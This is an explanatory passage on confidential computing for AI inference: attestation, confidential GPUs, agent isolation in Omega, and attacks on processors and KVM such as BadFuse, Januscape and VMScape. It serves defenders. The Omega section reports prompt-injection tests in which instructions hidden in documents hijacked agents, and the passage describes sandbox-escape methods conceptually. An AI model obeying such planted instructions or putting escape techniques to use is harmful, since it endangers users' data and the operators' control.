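TDX also encrypts each guest's memory with keys that the host can't access, but it relies more on software. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, a 2026 review, describes the TDX Module, a program that runs in a special processor mode and in reserved memory that neither the hypervisor nor devices can reach. A separate loader verifies the module before starting it. The hypervisor has to go through the module to manage a confidential guest, and only the module and the guest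 may read or write the guest's memory. pKVM has a similar role on a phone.

Both designs protect a whole virtual machine, so an AI company can run its usual Linux software with few changes. The drawback, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), is that the user must trust the guest's entire operating system, whereas Intel's older enclaves for single processes required trust in only a small library.

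### Checking the server before sending anything

Encrypted memory is of little use if the lawyer can't tell whether the server has it. Malware could start the AI service in an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it was confidential, or start a confidential one with altered software inside. Attestation lets the lawyer's software check for both. On an AMD server it works like this:

1. While the virtual machine is starting, the Secure Processor computes a measurement of its initial contents. It hashes each page together with the page's address, its permissions and the result so far, so a change to any page or to the loading order changes the final value.
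2. The lawyer's software sends the guest a random number.
3. The guest creates a key pair for an encrypted connection. It asks the Secure Processor for a report and supplies a hash of the public key and the random number to go in it.
4. The Secure Processor signs the report with a key that depends on secrets inside the chip and on the version of its firmware.
5. The lawyer's software verifies the signature, using certificates that lead back to AMD's root key. It also checks that the measurement is the expected one, that debugging is off and that the firmware is recent enough.
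6. If everything matches, the lawyer's software sends the question over a connection that only this guest can decrypt.

The random number proves that the report is new, and the hash ties it to the connection. A company that wants to keep its model secret can follow the same steps before it sends the weights or the key that decrypts them. An ordinary web browser doesn't make these checks, so the AI service would have to give the lawyer software that does.

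The lawyer's software also needs an expected measurement to compare against the reported one. Someone has to publish that expected value, and outsiders can confirm it only if they can rebuild the same software byte for byte. In a typical setup, the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and the first files that the kernel loads. It doesn't cover programs that the guest loads from disk or downloads later, unless the measured software checks them. It also doesn't show that the software is safe. Asad and colleagues note that a guest with a hidden backdoor would produce a valid report.

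### One prompt's trip through a confidential GPU

Large models need a GPU, but for a long time GPU memory was outside the virtual machine's protection. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips have a confidential mode that extends the protection to that memory. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes how the host can pass several of these GPUs through to one confidential virtual machine without being able to read the data they process.

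The guest shouldn't take the GPU on trust either, since the host chose it. *PAL\*M* (2026) points out that the guest must obtain an attestation token from the GPU to confirm that it has the expected configuration. Once it has done this, the lawyer's question travels as follows:

1. The question arrives over the encrypted connection. The host puts it, still encrypted, into a buffer that it shares with the guest.
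2. The guest copies the question into its private memory, decrypts it and divides it into tokens.
3. The GPU can't read the guest's private memory, so Nvidia's driver encrypts the tokens again, with a key that it shares with the GPU, and places them in another shared buffer. Engineers call this a bounce buffer.
4. The GPU fetches the tokens by DMA and decrypts them. The driver's commands to the GPU travel in encrypted form too.
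5. The GPU computes the answer. The weights and the record of the conversation remain in its own memory, and it rejects attempts by the host to read them. If the model is spread over several GPUs, they encrypt the data they exchange.
6. For each new token, the GPU encrypts the result and sends it back through a bounce buffer.
7. The guest decrypts the tokens, assembles the answer and sends it to the lawyer over the encrypted connection.

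Malware in the host can see how much data passes through the buffers and when, but not what the data contains. If the malware changes any of the encrypted data, the receiver will detect the change.

A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), could remove the need for bounce buffers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the device first proves its identity to the trusted software and sets up an encrypted link. If the guest then accepts the device, the device can access the guest's private memory directly through DMA. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its own SEV-TIO (Trusted I/O).

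This saves two copies and a round of software encryption, but it requires more trust in the device. A faulty GPU can already leak the prompts it receives, and with a direct link it might also expose other data in the guest's memory. The processor, the device and the guest must all support TDISP, and *CVM-Store* (October 2026) says the hardware isn't yet widely available.

### What confidential inference costs

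Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. Most of the variation seems to come from the software and the workload rather than encryption.

Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a demanding case in which a server with one Nvidia H100 had to keep loading and switching between three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without confidential mode, the server handled 45% to 70% more requests and the wait was 20% to 30% shorter. With a 40-second deadline, it answered about half of the requests in time in confidential mode and about 70% without it. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to encrypting each model on its way to the GPU.

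A server that keeps one model loaded does better. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, which is part of Mozilla, rented an H100 server from Google Cloud and sent it requests at a fixed rate.

| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 10 | 5 |
| Increase in time to first token | 21.8% | 27.8% |
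| Increase in time to full answer | 21.1% | 27.2% |
| Tokens per second, unprotected | 1,459 | 994 |
| Tokens per second, confidential | 1,239 | 820 |

The confidential server's throughput was 15.0% and 17.5% lower than the unprotected server's. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1%, but those figures are how much faster the unprotected server was. In confidential mode, the larger model's throughput stopped rising at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 without it. Wang, Waqas and Smith suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point. They ran the server with Secure Boot off, so their results describe its speed and not the security of a properly configured system.

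The lowest figures come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in good results, but their method is careful. They ran each test with and without protection on the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs and used TDX:

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
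|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% lower throughput |
| Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, patched software | About 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs | 1.5% lower throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs | About 3% lower throughput |
| The same, with answers of only 256 tokens | 14.4% lower throughput |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | Each step took 13% longer |

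The GPU's arithmetic was hardly slower. One cause of the delays was that each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and producing one token can require around 180 commands. In a synthetic test, sending those commands one at a time made each step take 2.41 times as long as it did without protection. Bundling them into a single command reduced that to 1.04 times.

The standard software also lost time collecting each finished token. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the transfer, but in confidential mode it had to wait. The patch moves collection to a separate thread so that the GPU can keep working. With several GPUs, encrypting the data they exchange adds a further delay, which patches can't remove. This delay affects short answers most because much of the exchange happens while the GPUs are processing the prompt.

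Asad and Grunseid also found that data reached the GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second, depending on the test, compared with about 52 without protection. A single processor core does the encryption for each GPU. This would explain why the server that kept swapping models did so badly. The software may have contributed to the slowdown in the Anonym test too, though that test didn't examine the causes. A company that serves one large model with up-to-date software can reasonably expect to lose a few percent of performance.

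### Arm's version for phones and other devices

Arm CCA could bring the same protection to the models on a phone. It adds a "realm world" next to the normal world, where Android runs, and TrustZone's secure world. The processor checks each memory access against a record of which world owns the page. Software in the normal world or TrustZone can't read a realm's memory, so a system like ASGARD would no longer have to trust TrustZone.

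The normal hypervisor still supplies a realm with memory and processor time. A small program called the Realm Management Monitor checks the hypervisor's actions and produces the attestation reports. The trusted computing base therefore still includes a kind of hypervisor, though developers have formally verified it.

*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) tests this with eight models, from a 9 MB image classifier to TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters. The phone starts a realm from a public, verified image. The realm sends its attestation report to the model's owner, who checks it and then sends the model over an encrypted connection. Apps in the normal world can submit inputs and receive answers but can't read the weights.

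Running a model in a realm took at most 22% more instructions than running it in an ordinary virtual machine. No chip supported CCA at the time, so the researchers used Arm's simulator, which counts instructions correctly but doesn't reproduce the timing of a real processor. They call the results preliminary. The models ran on the CPU, so the tests didn't measure the overhead of giving a realm an AI accelerator.

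The researchers also tested how well an attacker could tell whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Hiding the weights in a realm reduced the attacker's success rate by 8.3% on average. The gain was modest because the attacker can still learn something from the model's answers.

### Hostile virtual devices

A confidential virtual machine gets its disk, network card and other devices from a host that it doesn't trust. This is dangerous if its drivers were written the way they used to be, on the assumption that a device might be faulty but not malicious, and that whoever controlled the virtual devices already controlled the guest. If a driver uses a length or address from the host without checking it, malware in the host may be able to make the driver overwrite the guest's private memory, as it could with a Windows enclave that doesn't check such values.

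Hetzelt, Radev and colleagues (2021), in *VIA*, searched for such mistakes by fuzzing, a kind of automated testing that feeds a program large amounts of random data and keeps the inputs that reach new parts of its code. They took these steps to make the tests fast:

- They ran the Linux kernel code and its driver as an ordinary program, without a virtual machine.
- They replaced the device with a simulated one. Whenever the driver read from the device's registers or from shared memory, it received the next piece of test data.
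- They sent an interrupt just when the driver was waiting for one.
- They removed the pauses that drivers include to give real hardware time to respond.

VIA ran an average of 570 tests a second, about 2,700 times as many as an earlier tool, Agamotto. It found 50 missing checks in 20 of the 22 drivers the researchers examined, all from a late-2020 version of Linux. To show that the flaws mattered, the researchers built three attacks in which a malicious hypervisor corrupted a guest's memory or ran its own code in the guest. The attacks worked on the generation of AMD protection before SEV-SNP. In theory, they also applied to SEV-SNP and TDX, since neither was designed to correct mistakes in the guest's drivers.

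Those findings led to several Linux patches, so the count of 50 describes the drivers of that time, not today's. Chip makers have since limited some of the host's other ways of attacking a guest. SEV-SNP has an optional mode to block false interrupts like those in *Heckler*. In this mode, the hypervisor can only signal that something has happened, and the guest decides how to respond. On newer chips, the guest can give the processor a list of the interrupts it will accept. TDISP will also help, because it lets a guest check the identity of a real device, which the guest can't do with a device the host imitates.

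Other data from the host can still be dangerous. In 2025, Takekoshi and colleagues described BadAML, an attack using the tables that describe the hardware to an operating system. The host supplies these tables, which can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs. The attestation report doesn't cover the tables, so a guest can pass every check and then run the attacker's code. A cautious AI company would build a guest with as few drivers as possible and treat everything the host provides as hostile input.

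### Omega: dividing up a confidential virtual machine

Memory encryption protects a guest's data from the host, but not from malware already inside the guest. If an AI agent opens a document with a hidden exploit and the malware takes over the guest's kernel, it can read the weights, every user's prompts and the agents' access tokens, because the memory controller decrypts data for any code that runs in that guest. An attestation report from before the attack would not reveal the compromise.

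Each agent could have its own confidential virtual machine, but in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) measured a startup time of about 18 seconds for each one, and an AMD server can run only about 500 at once. Their system, Omega, puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and divides it from within.

Omega uses a part of SEV-SNP called virtual machine privilege levels. There are four, numbered from 0, and lower numbers have more power. They work independently of the division between kernel and applications. For every page, the Reverse Map Table records what each level may do with it, so even a kernel can't read a page if its level lacks permission. Omega uses three of them:

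| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted monitor | Sets the other levels' permissions and keeps measurements of the software that has loaded |
| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Operates the GPU and storage, starts agents and checks their requests |
| 2 | The agents and the language model | Handle users' tasks, each in its own separate memory |

In this design, malware that takes over one agent can't read the other agents' data or the weights. It also can't use the network or the disk directly, and has to send requests to the orchestrator, which checks each one against a policy written in advance. A policy might list the files an agent may open or limit it to buying an item once. Omega encrypts the agents' long-term memory before storing it on the host's disk, and uses a counter to detect whether the host has restored an old version.

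The agents all share level 2, so the software at level 1 keeps them apart. The researchers built the level 1 platform on Linux. If malware exploited a flaw in that copy of Linux, it could probably reach every agent and the model, though not the monitor at level 0.

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies by hiding malicious instructions in the material that an agent read. Without policies, 90% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the type. None succeeded once the policies were in place, although for one of the five types Omega relied on the user to refuse a suspicious request. The researchers wrote each policy with a known attack in mind, so a real company would probably block fewer attacks. The attacks also made agents less useful. One model chose the right tool 99% of the time in normal use but 71% under attack, and the policies raised this only to 81%.

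Their performance tests compared Omega with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent:

- An agent started about 181 times as fast, in roughly a tenth of a second.
- A group of agents needed about a tenth of the memory.
- Each turn of a task took 5% to 20% less time. It still took 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, neither of which protects against the host.
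- Checking a request against a policy took about 40 milliseconds, while the language model needed about 1.7 seconds to respond.

Attestation added an initial delay of 8.3 seconds to verify the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent. Omega can reuse most of these results, and a report on a single task takes about 0.2 seconds.

The prototype in these tests didn't yet have the privilege levels or the measured startup. Bodea and colleagues separately timed a switch between levels at about a hundredth of a millisecond, and estimated that switching would lengthen a task by at most 0.03%. That estimate is plausible because agents make few requests, but the division between levels, which is supposed to contain malware inside the guest, remains untested.

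### Attacks on the processor's protection

A confidential virtual machine replaces trust in the hypervisor with trust in the chip, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around the chip's defences. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, survey many of them. These are some of the main ones since 2024:

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | The server's memory modules, or in some cases only software | Makes a module report twice its real size, so that two addresses lead to the same data |
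| Battering RAM | A cheap device between the processor and its DDR4 memory | Does the same while the server is running |
| TEE.fail | Equipment that monitors the DDR5 memory connection | Extracts a key that Intel TDX uses for attestation, and weakens AMD's encryption |
| RMPocalypse and Fabricked | Control of the host while SEV-SNP is starting | Undermine the checks on memory ownership |
| StackWarp | Control of the hypervisor | Corrupts data in a guest or changes what its programs do |
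| BadFuse | Control of the host and its firmware | Forges attestation reports on AMD's first SEV-SNP chips |

Malware can't attach equipment to a memory module, so the physical attacks are mainly a concern if the cloud company has a dishonest employee. AMD doesn't include these attacks among the threats SEV-SNP is meant to stop. A customer therefore has to trust the company that maintains the hardware, even though that company usually runs the hypervisor too. AMD did respond to BadRAM by adding a check for duplicate addresses at startup, and the attestation report shows whether the server has completed it. Battering RAM gets around the check by creating duplicate addresses only after startup.

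A physical attack on one server can also put users of other servers at risk. An attacker who extracts an attestation key could sign false reports for other machines. Malware on an unmodified server could then send the lawyer's software a convincing report and read the question, because it would be processed in an ordinary virtual machine instead of a confidential one.

AMD has released updates to its firmware and microcode (the low-level instructions inside the processor) to fix flaws that a malicious hypervisor could exploit. Each update raises a version number in the attestation report, so the lawyer's software can refuse to use a server that hasn't installed it. Most users have no comparable way to guard against an outdated kernel.

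BadFuse, an attack that uses only software, undermines that safeguard. AMD's signing keys depend on the firmware version, and old firmware isn't supposed to be able to produce the key for a newer one. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the Secure Processor of a chip from the Milan generation, the first with SEV-SNP. They found that they could overwrite the chip's permanent secrets. By changing them and observing the effects, they could recover the secret from which the chip derives all its keys. With it, an attacker can sign a report that claims any firmware version.

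The attacker must first exploit the older flaw, and for that reason AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action. But malware that controls the host can install old firmware, and the faulty code is in a part of the chip that AMD can't update. As far as the researchers have shown, the attack doesn't work on generations after Milan. AMD's certificates identify the generation, so a user with valuable secrets can reject any server with a Milan chip.

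A malicious hypervisor can also use side channels, because it can observe which pages a guest uses and how long the guest's operations take. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites two attacks on TDX, TDXdown and TDXploit, that run a guest one instruction at a time to observe it more closely. On AMD chips, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so the hypervisor can tell when a value changes or returns. CipherSteal, a 2025 attack, used this kind of leak to recover neural network inputs, which on an AI server would be the users' data.

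AMD's newer chips can also hide the encrypted data from the hypervisor. A guest can require this feature before it starts, and the attestation report shows whether it is on. The feature prevents software from exploiting this leak, but an attacker using TEE.fail can still observe the encrypted data on its way to memory. AMD has also reduced some leaks through shared parts of the processor, but it does not promise to prevent side channels in general. Ordinary virtual machines have similar leaks.

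## KVM: how hypervisor isolation has been broken

Most of the designs described so far fail if malware breaks into the hypervisor. Researchers have shown several ways to break into KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel. Felix Wilhelm of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, wrote in 2021 that apart from Microsoft's Azure, almost all large cloud providers ran on KVM.

Suppose a server runs two virtual machines. One, named web, handles requests from the internet, and the other, named model, holds an AI application with its weights and access tokens. Malware with root in web attempts an escape, which means breaking out of a guest and into the host. An ordinary KVM host can read the memory of all its guests, so a successful escape gives the malware everything in model. If model were a confidential virtual machine, the malware would also need an attack on encrypted memory.

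### Where the flaws arise

KVM shares its work with another program. The part in the kernel manages the processor and memory, while an ordinary program on the host starts each virtual machine and provides most of its devices. That program is usually QEMU, though Amazon wrote a smaller one called Firecracker and Android uses crosvm. Flaws can arise in several places:

| Place | Its job | A typical mistake | What the attacker may gain |
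|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction handling | Carry out instructions that a guest may not run directly | Giving the guest access to a processor setting that belongs to the host | The host kernel |
| Page tables | Keep each guest within its own memory | Using a table page after releasing it | The host kernel |
| Nested virtualisation | Let a guest run a hypervisor of its own | Trusting settings that the guest can still change | The host kernel |
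| Emulated devices | Imitate disks, network cards and displays | Accepting a length or address without checking it | The host program, or the kernel if the device code runs there |
| Host program | Start the virtual machine and hold its memory | Running with more privileges than it needs | Whatever that program can access |

A cloud copy of Windows needs nested virtualisation, which means running a hypervisor inside its virtual machine, because the secure level that protects Credential Guard and Recall depends on Hyper-V.

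Running an inner guest complicates the page tables. In the toy computer, the infected system's page 40 is real page 140. If that system uses its page 40 as the inner guest's page 7, reaching the real page takes two translations, from 7 to 40 and then from 40 to 140. The processor has only one second-stage lookup, so KVM combines the two translations in software and writes a "shadow" table that maps 7 directly to 140. Whenever the infected system changes its own table for the inner guest, KVM has to correct the shadow table.

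KVM turns on nested virtualisation by default for Intel and AMD chips. Malware in any guest can therefore attack the nested virtualisation code unless the host's administrator or the host program has disabled the feature.

### CVE-2021-29657: an escape without QEMU

When Wilhelm wrote about KVM in 2021, most of its disclosed flaws and all its public exploits involved QEMU. Wilhelm looked for a flaw in KVM's kernel code instead and found CVE-2021-29657 in the code for nested virtualisation on AMD chips.

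Before starting an inner guest, the outer guest fills in a control block, a set of memory fields that describe the inner guest. KVM checked these fields in the outer guest's memory, then copied them and used the copy without checking it. An outer guest with more than one processor core could change a field between the check and the copy. Watson warns developers of Windows enclaves about the same kind of mistake.

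The altered setting could make KVM confuse the inner guest's saved state with the outer guest's. As a result, the processor could keep using a permission list after KVM had released its memory. The list determines which of the processor's internal registers a guest may access, and some of those registers control the whole computer. Wilhelm used access to these registers to run code in the host's kernel.

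The fix was to reverse the order, so KVM now copies the settings before checking them.

The attack was more serious because it didn't need a flaw in a device emulator. An administrator can restrict QEMU so that an attacker who takes it over gains little, but can't restrict the host's kernel in a comparable way. Cloud companies that had replaced QEMU with their own software were also exposed if they used the faulty version of KVM, because they rarely make large changes to KVM itself.

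The flaw became exploitable in Linux 5.10, and developers patched it at the end of March 2021, about five months after the faulty code appeared. Wilhelm expected that most real servers had never run the faulty code. Turning the flaw into a working escape from the virtual machine took several weeks of expert work.

Since 2024, Google has offered up to $250,000 for a full escape from KVM, which suggests that escapes were hard to find when it set the reward. But by 2026, AI systems had found new flaws in standard virtual-machine software. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) describes one in Linux's device code. These discoveries weaken the assumption that escapes are rare and expensive.

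### Page-table flaws in 2026

In July 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Januscape, a flaw that had been in KVM since August 2010. The Hacker News (2026) explains that KVM keeps a record of each shadow table and reuses old tables where it can. KVM looked for a match by address alone, although two tables of different types can have the same address. When it reused a table of the wrong type, it lost track of which pages belonged to which table.

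Usually the kernel detects the inconsistency and stops, which crashes every virtual machine on the server. In rarer cases it writes to memory that it has already freed. Kim published only the exploit that causes the crash but reports having a second one that runs code on the host as root. The patch added one line that compares the type as well as the address.

Januscape requires nested virtualisation. It also requires root in the guest, which the malware in web already has. It doesn't involve QEMU. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* gives it a severity of 7.8 out of 10, while the main public record gives 8.8. The two scores reflect different assessments of how hard the attack is.

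Several other flaws became public in 2026:

- Developers fixed a related error in the shadow tables in May.
- In June, Kim published ITScape, the first public demonstration of an escape from KVM on Arm chips. The fault was in the code that imitates an interrupt controller.
- Zapscape, another flaw that Kim disclosed, was also in the shadow tables. The Hacker News reported in August that it could run commands on the host with root privileges.
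- In November, KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* described a flaw in nested virtualisation on AMD chips that exposed the host's memory.

Four of these five flaws, including Januscape, were in shadow tables or nested virtualisation. Red Hat recommends turning off nested virtualisation on hosts without the Januscape patch. The company in the example can do so without losing anything it uses, because neither web nor model runs its own hypervisor. A cloud company would have to take the feature away from customers who use it.

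### VMScape: a leak through the branch predictor

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, exploits branch prediction. When a program reaches a branch, the processor predicts which instructions come next and starts running them early. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its caches. In a Spectre attack, one program trains the branch predictor so that another program briefly runs the wrong instructions and leaves traces that reveal a secret.

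Processor makers had already added defences to stop a guest from influencing predictions in the host's kernel, but they hadn't fully separated the guest from QEMU. The Linux kernel documentation page *VMSCAPE* explains that Linux applied its older protection for ordinary programs only when it switched between programs. When a guest needs a device, QEMU can start running without such a switch, so it runs with predictions that the guest has trained.

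The kernel's developers list these chips as affected:

- AMD's Zen series, which had reached Zen 5 when the researchers published
- one family of chips from Hygon, a Chinese company
- Intel's Skylake generation, apart from versions with a later protection called Enhanced IBRS
- Intel's Cascade Lake generation
- Intel chips from Alder Lake onwards

The researchers built complete attacks on Zen 4 and Zen 5. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* reports a leak rate of 32 bytes a second on Zen 4. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, finding and copying a disk encryption key took about 18 minutes (1,092 seconds).

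At that rate, copying the 7.5 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 8B would take more than seven years, but copying a 64-character access token would take two seconds once the attacker knew where it was. The attack reads the memory of the QEMU process that serves the attacker's own guest. Because model has a separate QEMU process, malware in web can't use the attack to read model's memory directly. It could steal a key that QEMU uses for web's disk, and that key could also decrypt model's disk if the company used the same one for both.

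Malware already inside the model's virtual machine could benefit more. Linux kernel developers warn that a program without root privileges in a guest may be able to use QEMU to attack that guest's own kernel. The program might then get secrets that the guest's kernel is supposed to keep from it.

Linux now clears the branch predictor before control passes from a guest to QEMU. It skips this step when control returns to the guest without going through QEMU. If two threads share a processor core, the administrator should also turn on a setting that keeps their predictions separate. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* recommends different measures for some Intel chips because those measures may be faster than a full clear.

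Linux Journal's *VMScape* puts the slowdown at about 1% for light workloads and 5% or more for those with heavy disk or network traffic, which use QEMU more often. The slowdown should be closer to 1% for a server that keeps its model loaded and spends most of its time computing.

VMScape didn't affect Xen, the hypervisor in Qubes. Solar Designer (2025), in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, quotes the Xen developer Olivier Lambert, who explains that Xen puts a guest's request in a queue for dom0 instead of starting a device emulator directly. The emulator is therefore much less likely to run on the same processor core right after the guest.

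### Removing devices and rewriting the host program

If a virtual machine has no display or sound card, malware inside it can't exploit flaws in the code that imitates them. But an AI application's protection depends mostly on which devices the infected virtual machine has. Removing devices from model does little to stop malware in web, and web needs at least a disk and a network card to do its job. The company would have to remove unneeded devices from every virtual machine on the server or move model to its own server.

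QEMU is written in C, which lets a programmer accidentally write past the end of a buffer or use memory after releasing it. Firecracker and crosvm are written in Rust, whose compiler rejects most such mistakes. Wilhelm expected Rust to prevent the large majority of the bugs that researchers had found in older host programs.

Rust can't prevent logic errors, such as one on Arm chips in the jailer, a program that comes with Firecracker. The jailer puts each virtual machine's host program in a restricted environment and removes its privileges before it starts, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over the host program. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) describes how the jailer, while it still had root privileges, wrote to a file and changed the file's owner without checking that the path led to the right file. Amazon has fixed the flaw.

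Even a small, carefully written host program relies on the host's kernel. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux's networking code that the researcher Paulos Yibelo found during a security challenge run by the cloud company Vercel. Vercel runs each customer's code in a Firecracker virtual machine, and Yibelo's firm found no mistakes in how Vercel had set up these machines. But the host's kernel had to process packets from each guest, and a malformed packet could carry about 32 bytes of the host's memory back to the guest.

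Yibelo demonstrated the leak on Vercel's live servers. Vercel said nobody in the challenge had read a customer's data. On test machines, the same flaw let a guest crash the host or take it over. The patch checks part of each packet at five places in the kernel, but its developer describes it as "a defence in depth measure" and says a fuller check is still needed.

### Smaller hypervisors and faster patches

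PwnEscape is a strong argument for moving memory isolation out of the main kernel. In ordinary KVM, the networking code has the same privileges as the code that separates guests, so a flaw in the networking code can defeat that separation. On a host with pKVM, an attacker who took over the networking code would still need a flaw in pKVM to read the AI application's weights.

Separating a hypervisor from Linux doesn't by itself make it secure. Xen is separate from Linux and has a long record of security advisories, and even a hypervisor as small as pKVM had serious flaws after its SESIP certification.

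Faster patching helps once somebody has reported a flaw. The Januscape patch entered the main version of Linux on 19 June and the maintained older versions on 4 July, two days before the public disclosure. On the day of disclosure, Debian had fixed its testing versions but not the stable ones that most servers use. Five days later, Arnold (2026) confirmed in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that all Ubuntu releases were affected. Debian's stable releases again had no fix when KBY Technologies reported on the AMD flaw in November.

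Testing causes part of the delay, because a faulty kernel update can stop a server from starting. The free Linux distribution AlmaLinux asked volunteers to test its Januscape patches before releasing them to everyone (AlmaLinux, 2026). Two months earlier, during a run of other kernel flaws, it had told those volunteers that "four kernel rebuilds in two weeks is a lot to ask".

Installing a new kernel normally requires restarting the host, which interrupts its virtual machines unless the operator moves them elsewhere first. Live patching avoids this by replacing the faulty code while the kernel is running, but each kernel version needs its own live patch. TuxCare, which sells live patching, was still preparing its patches for Zapscape when it published its advice. In the meantime, it told customers to move untrusted guests to a host that already had the fix.

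News of a flaw can also spread slowly. Nobody mentioned VMScape on oss-security, a mailing list where Linux developers share security problems, until two months after its disclosure. News of processor flaws usually reaches the list through Xen's advisories, and Xen hadn't issued one because VMScape didn't affect it.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Testing can find flaws but can't show that none remain. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), Shih-Wei Li, Xupeng Li and colleagues at Columbia University describe SeKVM, their modified version of KVM for Arm chips. They used Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify that SeKVM isolates virtual machines.

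SeKVM's core of about 3,800 lines runs at EL2. The rest of KVM and the whole Linux kernel run at EL1, where the core restricts what they can access. The core controls the second-stage tables and the IOMMU, protects guests' registers and wipes pages before they change owner. pKVM splits code between EL2 and EL1 in much the same way.

The proof first shows that the core's code follows a precise specification, even when several processor cores run it at once. It then shows that, under this specification, neither Linux nor another virtual machine can read or change a virtual machine's private data.

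For the weights to stay secret, the infected system must get the same results, whatever it does, on two copies of the toy computer that differ only in the weights stored in page 540. If the results differed, it could learn something about the weights. The proof makes an exception for data that the virtual machine deliberately sends out, such as an encrypted block for its disk.

These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

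- The processor, its IOMMU and the firmware work as the researchers modelled them.
- The computer loads the genuine core when it starts.
- Coq and the tools that turn the source code into a running program are correct.
- The virtual machine encrypts its own disk and network traffic, and its software doesn't give away its secrets.
- The attacker has no physical access and doesn't use side channels.

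The original proof also assumed that all processor cores see changes to memory in the same order, which real Arm chips don't guarantee. Later in 2021, Tao and colleagues extended the proof to cover this behaviour.

If an attacker took over SeKVM's Linux host through a flaw like PwnEscape, the proof would still apply, because it assumes that Linux is hostile. The attacker could stop the AI application but not read its memory. The proof doesn't cover side-channel leaks like VMScape, or the Intel and AMD code that contained Januscape.

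In the researchers' tests, most applications ran less than 10% slower on SeKVM than on ordinary KVM. The proof applies only to the code that the researchers verified, so keeping it valid takes continuing work. If a phone maker added its own IOMMU driver to the core, as makers can with pKVM, someone would have to extend the proof to cover the driver.
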